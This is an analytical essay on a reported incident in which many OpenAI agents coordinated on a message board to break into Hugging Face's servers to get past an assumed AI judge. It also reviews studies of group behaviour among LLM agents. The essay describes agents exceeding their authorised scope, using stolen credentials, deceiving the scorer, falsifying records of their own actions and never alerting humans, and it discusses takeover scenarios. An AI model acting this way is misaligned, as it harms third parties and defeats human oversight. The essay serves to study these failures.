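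Calculating the flags evidently did not require the whole group. One agent proposed the method within an hour of the main board's creation, and agents on the smaller board discussed it too. Any agent that had calculated its flag and submitted it would have passed. The investigators did not establish how many did so. The board may have hurt the others' chances, because it spread the belief that a calculated flag would fail.

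## Why the agents joined an attack they knew was out of scope

An agent that had calculated its flag could have passed ExploitGym without accessing Hugging Face. Most of the agents that joined the attack apparently believed a calculated flag would fail. The evidence comes mainly from their chains of thought, which Greenblatt and his colleagues searched for the agents' reasons.

### Impossible tasks and an imaginary judge

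The instructions for each task said that any approach that didn't use the specified weakness would fail. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs, or roughly 270 to 360 of the 898 tasks, cannot be exploited in the intended way. They didn't include these tasks on purpose. It is often hard to tell whether a weakness in a program can be used to break in.

The creators' estimate of the number of impossible tasks is well above 198, the number of tasks that no model has solved at OpenAI. The estimate may be too high, or models may have passed some impossible tasks without using the specified weakness.

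The agents' belief about the scorer came from a good source, *ExploitGym* (2026), the paper that introduces the test. It describes two checks. The first confirms that the agent submitted the right flag. In the second, an AI judge reads the full record of the attempt to decide whether the agent used the specified weakness. OpenAI ran only the first check, but the agents had no obvious way to know that, and their instructions suggested that both checks would run.

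The belief gave agents a reason to keep working after they had the right flag. Suppose an agent thinks a judge will reject its calculated flag with probability $b$, and that more work will find a way past the judge with probability $c$. It can still submit the calculated flag when its budget runs out, so more work raises its chance of passing from $1-b$ to

$$(1-b) + bc$$

With $b = 90\%$ and $c = 10\%$, the chance rises from 10% to 19%. If the agent knew there was no judge, $b$ would be zero and the agent would gain nothing by continuing.

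Agents called themselves "poisoned" once the calculated flag had appeared in their transcripts, because they expected the judge to find it there and reject even a later, legitimate solution. A poisoned agent therefore saw little point in solving its task, even if the task was solvable. Agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task.

The successor hoped the reporting programs would show whether a volunteer had passed, which could have corrected the mistake, but even the most successful program didn't show this. The agent that invented them eventually judged the evidence for the calculated flag good enough to rely on, but the other agents never learned its result.

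The belief was false, but if OpenAI had used the judge described in the paper, the agents would have had the same reason to look for a way around it. A developer can't assume that adding such a judge will prevent this kind of attack, because a persistent agent may treat the judge as another obstacle.

### The reasons they wrote down

The investigators looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began and found that over 90% of them joined it. This rate is weak evidence about the tens of thousands of agents in the test as a whole, because most of them never used the board. The 533 had already spent hours among other agents that were looking for ways to cheat.

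The investigators had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, around 8 to 9 UTC on 11 July, and label the reasons they found for joining. One agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code or direct access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
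| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting a target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis gave each agent between three and four labels on average. It also assigned each agent a single main motive, which was to understand the scorer for about 60% of agents and to get solutions or earlier runs for about 30%. These motives overlap because a record of an earlier run might also show how the scorer worked.

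The figure of 97 is less informative than it looks because the investigators did not label the agents that stayed out of the attack. Much of the board was already working on the scorer, so those agents might well have received the same label.

The investigators also could not establish why some agents thought Hugging Face might host part of the scorer or the target programs. The successor assigned agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face and the targets. They found none, and the successor then seemed to lose interest, although its transcript ends soon afterwards. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's production systems had an even vaguer plan. It knew that another agent had searched a related dataset and found nothing, but reasoned that logs of failed runs might contain new ideas and that it had budget to spare.

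The figure for helping others seems low, because elsewhere on the board the agents usually shared discoveries freely, even when this didn't help with their own tasks. Explicit trades were rare, and the investigators did not notice agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. The label may understate the motive, because information about the scorer would have helped every agent on the board.

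### What the agents refused to do

One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task, but they searched only 10 to 30 transcripts. Some agents knew they were out of scope and many others probably did, but the search was too small to establish this for all 700.

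A few agents held back. One inferred that another agent had uploaded malicious datasets, called this malicious activity and decided not to take part. A second had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided on ethical grounds not to do either, but kept using stolen credentials.

In July, the essay *The Hugging Face Incident* asked whether the AI would have manipulated Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest way to get the answers. One episode partly answers this. An agent found login details for an email account in the Modal application that agents had broken into, and considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent complied. The veto apparently came from the same agent that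 had found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and the first flaw in Hugging Face's servers. That agent evidently objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a company's computers, a standard few people would consider sufficient.

The episode also shows that the agents asked one another for permission. An agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud service noted that no hold on the board prohibited their use, and took this as permission to see what the credentials could do. Another saw a private key exposed in some logs and posted an urgent call for containment on the board, which no person was reading.

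A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them sent an alert. One reasoned that its task did not include reporting exposed credentials, and another wrote that there was no user to notify. The agents did not look for a way to report, although they had internet access and spent days finding ways into systems they were not meant to access.

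### How far to trust the evidence

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Until the last visit, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI estimated covered roughly 30% of the messages about the attack. They then received about 1,200 transcripts, including some they already had, which covered slightly over 90% of the activity on the board. The main account of who did what is therefore fairly complete.

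The account of motives is weaker because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and Sol agents had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine diagnostics. The same bias could make the agents' reasons for joining look better than they were. The investigators did not have time to check the motive labels carefully, and they could not rule out that Sol had misled them. Relabelling a sample with another company's model would be an easy check, in line with Anderson's advice about monitors.

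OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and they could not run the research prototype. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and limited them to thirty verbatim chain-of-thought extracts, so many of the published "quotations" are paraphrases. Some readers have objected that an inquiry on these terms is not independent. The investigators took no payment but accepted free computing credits. They state that, apart from the removals marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

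Even a perfect reading of the transcripts might not reveal why the agents acted. A chain of thought comes before the action, so it is better evidence than the explanation PocketOS's agent gave after deleting a database. The investigators also found no agent altering its chain of thought to fool the scorer. But a model can write a plausible reason for something it would have done anyway. One researcher told the investigators that agents could have followed requests they found on the board because the models were trained to collaborate. A model trained this way might join any group it met and write that joining would help its task.

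The agents' behaviour gives some support to both readings. The successor seemed to drop the attack once its stated reason for it failed, as we would expect if the reason mattered. But the agent that wanted the logs of failed runs carried on with hardly any reason.

### Cotra's reading and the replies

Cotra, one of the three investigators, had expected to find the agents stealing answer keys. In a personal essay published with the report, she wrote that the incident was much more serious than that. Compared with the cheating that was publicly known six months earlier, she felt it was more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

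Cotra was comparing this incident with cases in which a single agent edited a test or opened an answer file. In this one, over a thousand agents worked together for days, sometimes at the expense of their own tasks, and put great effort into deceiving the scorer. She argues that another jump of this size could lead agents to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. She expects the leading agents to be capable of this within about six months, though her estimate does not extend to a takeover. Such an operation might then draw in newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gain influence as staff handed over more of their work.

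One reader replied that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to finish their tasks, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped them do so. This fits the motive labels, since nearly all the agents were labelled as trying to get past the scorer. It explains less well why some agents gave up their own chances to help others. It also doesn't fully answer Cotra, because a hidden operation could still be useful to an agent aiming only for a passing score.

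OpenAI describes the incident as "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" and attributes it to a rare combination of circumstances. The company has an obvious interest in this explanation. Its researchers also told the investigators that these models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May, so that part of the combination was not very rare. But *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* quotes the company calling the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

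Cotra's "halfway" is hard to assess because nobody has a way to measure the distance. Her argument depends most on whether agents that try to fool a scorer would also try to fool people. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid human detection, although Sol carried out that search too. But agents falsified small parts of the records of their own actions, and people would have relied on the same records, so the agents already had some of the skills for deceiving people, even if they had little interest in doing so.

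### Runs that would separate the three views

The attack would have failed without a route to the internet, which supports the access view. But access doesn't explain why the agents used stolen credentials and left the email account alone, when they could have used both.

If the training view is right, different models should behave differently on the same board. A rough calculation suggests that they did. The investigators' main set has 1,074 transcripts from the research prototype and 122 from Sol, and they estimate that the prototype accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. If 700 agents attacked, about 62% of the prototype's agents on the board took part, compared with about 29% of Sol's. The estimate for Sol is sensitive to rounding, and Sol's agents may have had different budgets or run at different times.

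Participation jumped after one agent posted a working method for extracting data. Agents may have joined because others were joining, as we would expect if interaction was the main cause. But every agent that read the post also learned that the attack now worked, so each could have decided to join independently.

OpenAI could tell these possibilities apart by running the agents in a closed environment with an imitation of Hugging Face and giving them the same access in every run. In one set of runs, each agent would again have a private package store, but the store would already contain the working method. If these lone agents used the method about as often as agents on a board did, the group did little to persuade the agents on the board.

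For a second comparison, OpenAI could give agents tasks from the other 700 in ExploitGym, each of which at least one model has solved, and place those agents on a board where others were already attacking. Most of them should solve their tasks and leave if blocked tasks and persistence drive the behaviour, but many should join the attack anyway if the group draws them in. The July data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because so few of the tasks discussed on the board were solvable.

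OpenAI could test the training view more directly by placing a few agents that run on a more cautious model among many copies of the prototype, then reversing the proportions. If training determines whether agents join, each model should join at about its usual rate in both groups. If the cautious agents join much more often when surrounded by the prototype, the group is changing what they do.

The agents' own explanation, that they attacked to get past a judge, needs a different test. OpenAI could truthfully tell the agents on some boards that the scorer checks only the flag. If getting past a judge was their main reason, the attack should almost disappear on those boards. If it continued, their written reasons were probably not the main cause.

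Each of these comparisons would need many separate boards. The 533 agents in July read one another's messages, so for questions about the group they are closer to one observation than to 533. Repeating the incident at full size would be expensive, since the investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits just to analyse it. Much smaller groups would be cheaper but might behave differently.

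## What experiments with groups of agents have found

OpenAI has not published the comparisons that would show how much its message board contributed to the July attack. Other researchers have run much smaller experiments with groups of agents, and they can often change one condition and repeat the run. They have found undesigned group behaviour in models from several companies, although most of it is far milder than an attack on another company's servers.

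### Two weeks in a live laboratory

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a test in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break a set of agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging services. Each had its own virtual machine and email account, and could chat on Discord, run commands and rewrite its own instructions. Four of the six main agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and the other two (Doug and Mira) used Claude Opus 4.6.

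Shapira and colleagues report eleven cases in detail, plus five in which their attacks mostly failed. They wanted to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one example of each. They did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so the cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice against letting several people use one agent.

In many of the cases, a person misled a single agent. One researcher invented an urgent problem and got Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher. Another took the display name of Ash's owner, opened a new private chat and persuaded Ash to wipe its memory files. These serious security failures could have happened even if Ash had been the only agent in the laboratory.

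The most disproportionate act of destruction also involved a single agent, Ash. A researcher who did not own Ash gave it a fictional password to keep secret, and later asked it to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting an email. When she kept pressing, it offered to reset its email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. She approved, and did so again when Ash asked a second time. Ash then erased its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the online mailbox, and Ash's owner had to reinstall the email software. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash could have asked the researcher to change the password.

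This resembles the PocketOS case, where an agent also deleted a lot to solve a small problem. But Ash asked for confirmation twice, which didn't help because the person it asked had no authority over the owner's email. A company that requires a second approval also has to make sure the agent can tell who is authorized to give it.

### Agents that changed what other agents did

In the clearest case of one agent influencing another, the influence was helpful. A researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Mira moved it, but Doug refused. Their owner then reminded both agents to check their email, and each posted a summary of its recent work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that the researcher was probing both of them for information about their systems. Mira agreed and said it would refuse such requests in future.

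Nobody had asked Doug to warn Mira, and Mira had already shown what it would do without the warning. But the researchers could not find the new policy in Mira's memory files. An agent with no record of a policy may well not follow it in its next session, so Doug's influence may have lasted only as long as the conversation.

In a more worrying case, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server, and Ash saved a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which Ash was supposed to behave in particular ways. One holiday required Ash to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and Ash sent emails to Flux to try to do this. Ash refused about half of the researcher's requests to follow the document, but complied in every case once the researcher had reworded the instructions. Ash also shared the link with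 another agent without being asked, which extended the reach of the researcher's attack.

Another researcher tried to get an agent to publish a fake system update with hidden instructions for any agent that read it to send its identifier to an outside address. But the agent decoded the instructions and refused to post them.

Early in the study, a user prompted the agents Ash and Flux every few messages, which made them appear to be stuck in an endless conversation. Their owner panicked and took Flux down. The researchers then tried to produce a loop on purpose by telling each agent to answer the other with its thoughts and a further question. The agents ended the conversation themselves after about an hour. By then they had designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had requested, and Flux had set up a background job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

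In another attempt, Flux read its own earlier messages in the shared channel and concluded that a second copy of itself had written them. It began publishing its source code to compare itself with the supposed copy. Shapira and colleagues count this among failures that have no counterpart in single-agent systems. That seems too strong, because an agent alone in a channel could also misread its own posts.

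They also argue that agents can give one another false confidence. A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor controlled his Discord account. Both correctly rejected the email. But they checked the story with the Discord account that the email said was compromised, and one agent then praised their agreement as "good redundancy". Doug and Mira ran on the same model and had each rejected the email before they compared notes, so they may have made the same judgement separately, with little influence on each other.

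The agents were also surprisingly passive. OpenClaw lets an agent schedule its own work, but these agents rarely did so unless their owners told them to, and they kept asking for detailed instructions. OpenAI's research prototype, which was trained to be highly persistent, behaved very differently when it had a way to reach other agents. The contrast gives some support to the training view, although the tasks and the number of agents also differed.

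### How 24 agents come to prefer one letter

The experiment on social conventions that *Science Advances* published in 2025 is much more tightly controlled. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), the earlier version of that article, describes a game for groups of 24 agents. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent's prompt includes its last five rounds, but not the fact that the agent belongs to a group.

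The groups came to agree on one letter with each of the four models tested, three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. In a simpler version with two letters, an agent running on Llama 3.1 kept its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch, which helps explain the agreement. Simple programs without a language model also reach agreement in this game, and the researchers found that a mathematical model of such programs described the language-model agents well.

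In the version with two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time over 10,000 trials. This is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, but groups of these agents favoured M.

Ashery and colleagues traced the preference to how agents responded to their first few rounds. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match its partner both times, returned to M 84.8% of the time. An agent with the opposite history returned to Q only 45.1% of the time. By their third round, agents chose M about 56% of the time. Each extra M made it more likely that another agent would match on M and keep it, so M's small advantage grew.

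The individual agents were unbiased only when their memory was empty, so the usual summary, that a group can be biased when no individual is, needs qualifying. The model itself responds lopsidedly to a history, and a researcher can find this by giving one agent an invented history. But an engineer who had never run the group would have little reason to try the histories that matter. The group's preference also develops only through play between agents, so it fits the definition of emergent behaviour.

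In some of the other results, individual agents already had preferences. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A because individual agents overwhelmingly picked it from the start. With ten letters, the two newer Llama models also already had individual preferences.

To test how many agents it takes to overturn an established letter, Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the alternative. With Llama 3, about 2% of the group, or one agent in a group of 48, was enough to overturn the weaker letter. With Llama 2, overturning the stronger letter took 67%. Groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents. Comparable experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%.

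This fits Granovetter's point that small differences between members can decide what a group does. It also means a threshold measured with one model is a poor guide to the threshold for another. Each group consisted of copies of a single model, paired at random, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen in a mixed group or a realistic network.

### Roles that nobody assigned

In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) put seven different models into a group chat to plan a project. In most runs, the project was a food delivery app with a budget of €50,000. The prompt gave each agent a name and listed the other agents, but assigned no roles. The study covers 208 runs under twelve sets of conditions.

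Two other language models labelled each of the 13,786 messages for behaviour such as leading, agreeing or discussing technical design. El Kandoussi then used cosine similarity to compare how often each agent showed each kind of behaviour. Cosine similarity is 1 when two agents show the same mix of behaviours and falls as the mixes diverge.

| Condition | Average similarity between agents |
|---|---|
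| Different models, neutral names | 0.56 |
| Same, without the list of other agents | 0.56 |
| Same, without the agent's own name | 0.68 |
| Same, with real model names | 0.77 |
| Eight copies of one Llama model | 0.85 |
| Different models, empty prompt | 0.89 |

Agents behaved more differently from one another when they ran on different models than when they ran on copies of the same one. The obvious explanation is that each model has its own tendencies. If one tends to give instructions and another tends to agree, they will seem to have divided up the roles even if neither is responding to the other.

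El Kandoussi ran a control in which each agent worked alone. In this control, 4.2% of messages showed any of the labelled behaviours, compared with 64.3% in the groups. But an agent working alone has nobody to lead or agree with, so most of this drop was almost inevitable. The fall in technical discussion, from 39% in the groups to 4% alone, is more informative, since an agent can discuss technical design alone. It suggests that working in a group changed what the agents wrote about, but it does not show that they adopted roles in response to one another. A better test of that would be to remove whichever agent usually leads and see whether another starts leading.

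An eighth model in the experiment had been withdrawn from service and returned only error messages, so the group was always missing a member. In the 21 runs under the basic conditions, the other agents reacted to its absence 13 times, in six of the runs. In eight of these reactions, an agent only noted that the model was missing. In the other five, an agent took over its work or proposed a new division of tasks. This is evidence that agents can adjust to a group, but they did so neither reliably nor often. El Kandoussi also did not measure whether the groups produced better plans.

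### Riedl's test for coordination

Ten agents can produce an orderly result without coordinating. In the number-guessing game that Riedl used in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, every agent might lower its guess after being told "too high" and raise it after "too low". The total of their guesses would move in a regular pattern, but only because all ten agents were responding to the same message.

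The game is hard for agents that behave identically. If ten agents all guess the same whole number, their total is a multiple of ten, so they can't hit a target of 73. They also tend to go too high together and then too low, or the reverse. The group can succeed reliably only if some agents act differently from the rest.

Riedl first converts each guess into its distance from an equal share of the target. If the target is 73, an equal share is 7.3, so a guess of 10 is 2.7 too high. The sum of these distances is the group's error, $V_t$, in round $t$.

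The next step is to find out whether the group's error predicts the next round's error better than the agents' separate guesses do. If $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s distance from its equal share, the score is

$$S = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

As before, $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A positive score means that the total contains predictive information that the individual guesses don't account for. A negative score is harder to interpret because the formula subtracts the same information several times if several agents provide it, which can hide real coordination.

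Riedl therefore adds two measures. The first is of synergy in pairs of agents, using their current guesses to predict their next ones. The second is of how well three agents together predict the group's next error, and whether they predict it better than the best pair among them.

Scores like these can be positive by chance, especially in short games, so Riedl compares them with scores from shuffled data. One shuffle mixes up which agent made which guess, removing any stable differences between agents. Another shifts the agents' guesses in time relative to one another, so each agent keeps its own pattern but is no longer aligned with the others. If the real group scores no higher than the shuffled versions, there is no evidence that it is more than a collection of separate agents.

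The main experiment tested 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first prompt explained only the game. The second also gave each agent an invented name, age, occupation and personality. The third kept these personas and added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

After Riedl corrected for general trends, groups of three agents predicted the next error better than chance only when they had been instructed to think about others. With that instruction, the agents also developed more stable differences from one another. But a third agent added almost nothing to the best pair. Riedl suggests that the agents had settled into a shared pattern by responding to the same feedback, which is a fairly simple form of coordination.

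No prompt led to a significantly higher success rate than the others. Riedl estimates that the added instruction helped indirectly by increasing synergy, but this result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. According to Riedl and Rosas, performance improved only when agents both shared a direction and contributed something different.

The evidence of coordination from this test is also strong only when Riedl pools all the groups. On the score in the formula above, about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance.

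Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Three did about as well as GPT-4.1, but a small Llama model mostly failed to stop overshooting. Qwen3, one of the successful models, sometimes got stuck reasoning about what the other agents would do.

### Teams that write code

Companies have also run large teams of coding agents, in conditions closer to a production environment than guessing games and group chats. Cursor reported in January 2026 that some of its agents held locks too long and avoided hard work. A lock reserves a file or task so that two agents don't change it at the same time.

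An agent may have a habit of holding locks too long, which does no harm when it works alone but can cause long delays in a team. If each agent needs a file for one minute but keeps it locked for ten, only six agents can use the file in an hour instead of sixty.

It is less clear why the agents avoided hard tasks. An agent working alone through a long list might also avoid them, which would make training the more likely explanation. Or an agent might leave them because other agents are available to take them. Cursor could test which explanation is right by giving one agent the whole list and counting how often it chose the hard tasks. The current evidence is a company's account of its own system rather than a controlled experiment.

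### Stories about human groups

Language models are trained on a vast amount of writing about how people behave in groups, including accounts of many of the experiments that researchers now repeat with agents. Van Duijn and colleagues' caution about Project Sid therefore applies to these experiments too.

In Generative Agents, a simulated town with 25 inhabitants, the agents spread invitations to a Valentine's Day party and turned up for it, some of them late. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, a user's prompt had started the plan. The agents did coordinate, but on an activity that a person had suggested and that many stories describe.

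Agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, have reportedly formed systems of government and a religion. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) warns against reading too much into such results, because researchers usually check whether the agents' conversation is plausible rather than whether they make decisions as people do. A small example of the problem comes from Shapira and colleagues' study, in which Ash's owner asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it. Ash then published a post on Moltbook about refusing harmful requests "even from authority figures", which readers unaware of the owner's request might take for a spontaneous declaration of independence.

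*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raises the same objection to the letter game. Researchers have studied naming games like this one for decades, so a model might recognise the game and repeat the usual outcome from its training data. In *Reply to “Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage”* (2025), the researchers who ran the game agree that contamination from training data is an important problem, but deny that it explains their main results.

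The objection is fairly strong against the finding that groups reach agreement, since a model could predict this from published accounts of the game. It is weaker against the preference for M, because those accounts give no reason to favour M over Q, and agents without a history didn't favour it. The training data must have shaped the lopsided responses somehow, but that is different from a model remembering the result.

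Whether agents are imitating a familiar story also matters less to a company with agents in its live systems than to a social scientist, because a deleted database does the company the same harm either way. But it does affect where the behaviour should be expected. If agents are imitating a story, the behaviour should appear wherever the setting resembles that story, even after researchers cut the links between the agents.

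Another criticism is that small changes in a prompt can change the result. Replacing neutral names with real model names made El Kandoussi's agents noticeably more alike, and one instruction changed how Riedl's groups coordinated. Van Duijn and colleagues add that in an open-ended simulation, a small variation in one agent can change how the whole group develops. A finding that rests on one prompt is therefore less trustworthy. This sensitivity isn't reassuring, though, because engineers change prompts in real systems all the time, and a group that behaved well under the old wording may not under the new one.

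The vocabulary adds to the confusion. Among people, a norm usually involves an idea of what they should do, and often disapproval of those who break it. In the letter game, a "convention" means that agents keep producing the same letter, and a "committed minority" is a group of agents that the researchers set to always give one answer. Mira's promise to refuse requests looks more like a norm, because it followed a warning from another agent and concerned what Mira should do. But even "policy" may be too strong a word for it, since nobody found a lasting record of the promise.

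## Could tests of single agents have predicted it?

The senior AWS employee who called Amazon's outages "small but entirely foreseeable" said this was because engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, according to The Decoder. Cotra wrote that the Hugging Face incident surprised her even though she had read OpenAI's first announcement before she began investigating it. She had pictured a few agents escaping separately, rather than 1,200 working in teams.

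These two people don't contradict each other, because one was talking about an agent with too much access and the other about a group of agents. Both spoke after the event, when an outage can look obvious. An outsider can also be surprised by something the company's own staff had expected. Asking what a test beforehand would have shown helps establish whether anyone could have predicted the behaviour.

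### One note in 10,000 runs

Suppose, for illustration, that one run in 10,000 ends with the agent leaving a note for other agents. The chance of seeing at least one note in $N$ runs is $1-(1-p)^N$, where $p = 0.0001$. This is about 1% for 100 test runs and about 86% for 20,000 live runs. The developer would need about 30,000 test runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. A hundred runs without a note are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would produce about 600 notes in 20,000 live runs.

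The calculation assumes that every run has the same chance of producing a note and that no run affects another. Neither assumption is realistic. The first known message on OpenAI's board came from an agent that lacked a file it needed. If only agents with blocked tasks leave notes, a test of solvable tasks will never produce one, however often the developer repeats it, while a test of blocked tasks might produce one quickly.

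The second assumption fails once a note stays where other agents can read it. The first agent had to come up with the idea of writing to strangers, but an agent that finds the note learns that other agents exist and where they look, so it only has to reply. Suppose 5% of the agents that run after the first note add a message of their own. If the 20,000 agents run one after another, they leave about 570 messages on average, compared with 2 if they could not see one another's notes. There is still a 14% chance that no agent writes the first note. The developer will therefore probably see either no messages or hundreds, which is one way threshold effects can arise.

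Ordinary tests miss this because they usually give each agent a fresh copy of the environment, without any note the last agent left. But a developer can write a note, put it in the store and run one agent at a time. If 5% of agents reply, 100 such runs have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one reply. A test of single agents could therefore have measured the more important of the two rates with very little effort, if somebody had thought of planting a note. By mid-May 2026, OpenAI's own store contained real notes that staff could have used.

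Testing a single agent with a planted note would show only how it responds to a first message. It would not have revealed the mailboxes, the recruiters or the successor that handed out work, because those developed from many rounds of replies.

### Why teams fail at their tasks

Researchers know more about the less dramatic problem of whether a team of agents will finish its work. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of agents working together in seven open-source systems. The systems failed at 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. Six experts studied about 150 of the records and sorted the failures into 14 types in three categories. A language model then labelled the full collection.

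| Category | Share of failures | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Checking it incorrectly (9.1%) |

In one record, a supervising agent told another agent to log in to a phone app with an email address. The second agent had looked up the documentation, which said the username was a phone number. It tried the email address anyway and reported only that the login details were wrong, so the supervisor never learned what to change.

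Most of the 14 types of failure don't need a second agent, however. An agent working alone can repeat a step or act against its own reasoning, although this scheme counts the second as misalignment between agents. Withholding information from another agent and ignoring another agent's input clearly require a group, but together they make up less than 3% of the failures. Tests of single agents could probably reveal many of the other types.

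The best evidence that testing single agents is not enough comes from changes Cemri and colleagues made to ChatDev, whose agents play the staff of a software company. Clearer roles raised its success rate by 9.4%, and an extra check against the overall goal raised it by 15.6%. The underlying model stayed the same, so testing it alone would have given the same result before and after each change.

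Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove these failures. Their data can't settle this because most of it comes from models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also define failure as not achieving the task. If a team of agents passed a test by stealing the answers and nobody noticed, it would count as a success, so these failure rates are weak evidence of how often agents go out of scope.

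Newer work suggests that a list of failures from one kind of team doesn't transfer well to another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that act for different people and keep information private. Step repetition, the most common failure in the earlier study, doesn't arise in the same form among these agents, and some of their failures have no counterpart in the earlier list. Failures can also be hard to notice. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing groups of agents, found that faulty runs often finish without an error message, and that language models judging the same output may disagree about what went wrong.

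### How errors grow in different arrangements

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a team's performance from measurable properties. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six tests, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the tools, prompts and total computation the same. In an independent team, the agents never communicate and a program joins their answers. In a centralised team, a coordinator checks the other agents' work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate, and a hybrid team does both.

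| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 |

The amplification factor of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the amount of text the agents produced, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It does not mean that independent teams get 17 times as many answers wrong. They failed at 63.0% of tasks and single agents at 53.4%, which is only about 1.2 times as many failures. Oddly, the factor is highest for agents that never communicate, even though Kim and colleagues counted no coordination failures among them. The factor also had no significant effect of its own on success once Kim and colleagues took the other measurements into account.

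The type of task mattered much more. A coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1% on financial analysis, where agents could study a company's filings and the news about it at the same time. Independent teams solved 17.0% of planning tasks in Minecraft, compared with 56.8% for a single agent. A single agent could make an item in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. A team with a coordinator gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, even though every agent could already see the inventory. It also spent much of its budget on messages.

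Kim and colleagues' statistical model accounts for about 37% of the variation in success on combinations it was not fitted to. A simpler version using only the strength of the AI model and the numbers of tools and agents accounts for 36%, so detailed measurements of how the agents coordinate add very little to predictions of the success rate. But the full model is better at choosing between arrangements, picking the best one in 87% of new cases, compared with 54% when choosing by the strength of the AI model alone. These cases came from the same six tests, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that success rates on an unfamiliar kind of task are much harder to predict.

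Kim and colleagues' most robust finding is that extra agents tend not to help when one agent already solves more than about 45% of the tasks. A test of a single agent is therefore a useful guide to whether a team will perform better. But the largest teams had nine agents, and the study did not measure unrequested behaviour. It also leaves open whether larger groups would organise themselves in useful ways.

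*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Sander, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models in teams of one, three, five and seven agents on system engineering tasks. With GPT-5-mini, accuracy rose with each step up to five agents and then fell. This partly conflicts with Kim and colleagues' finding that a coordinator made teams worse on an earlier selection of tasks from the same benchmark, probably because Sander and colleagues let larger teams use more computation, whereas Kim and colleagues held it fixed. Sander and colleagues ran their strongest model, GPT-5.3-Codex, only in the team of five, so their results can't show whether stronger models change the pattern.

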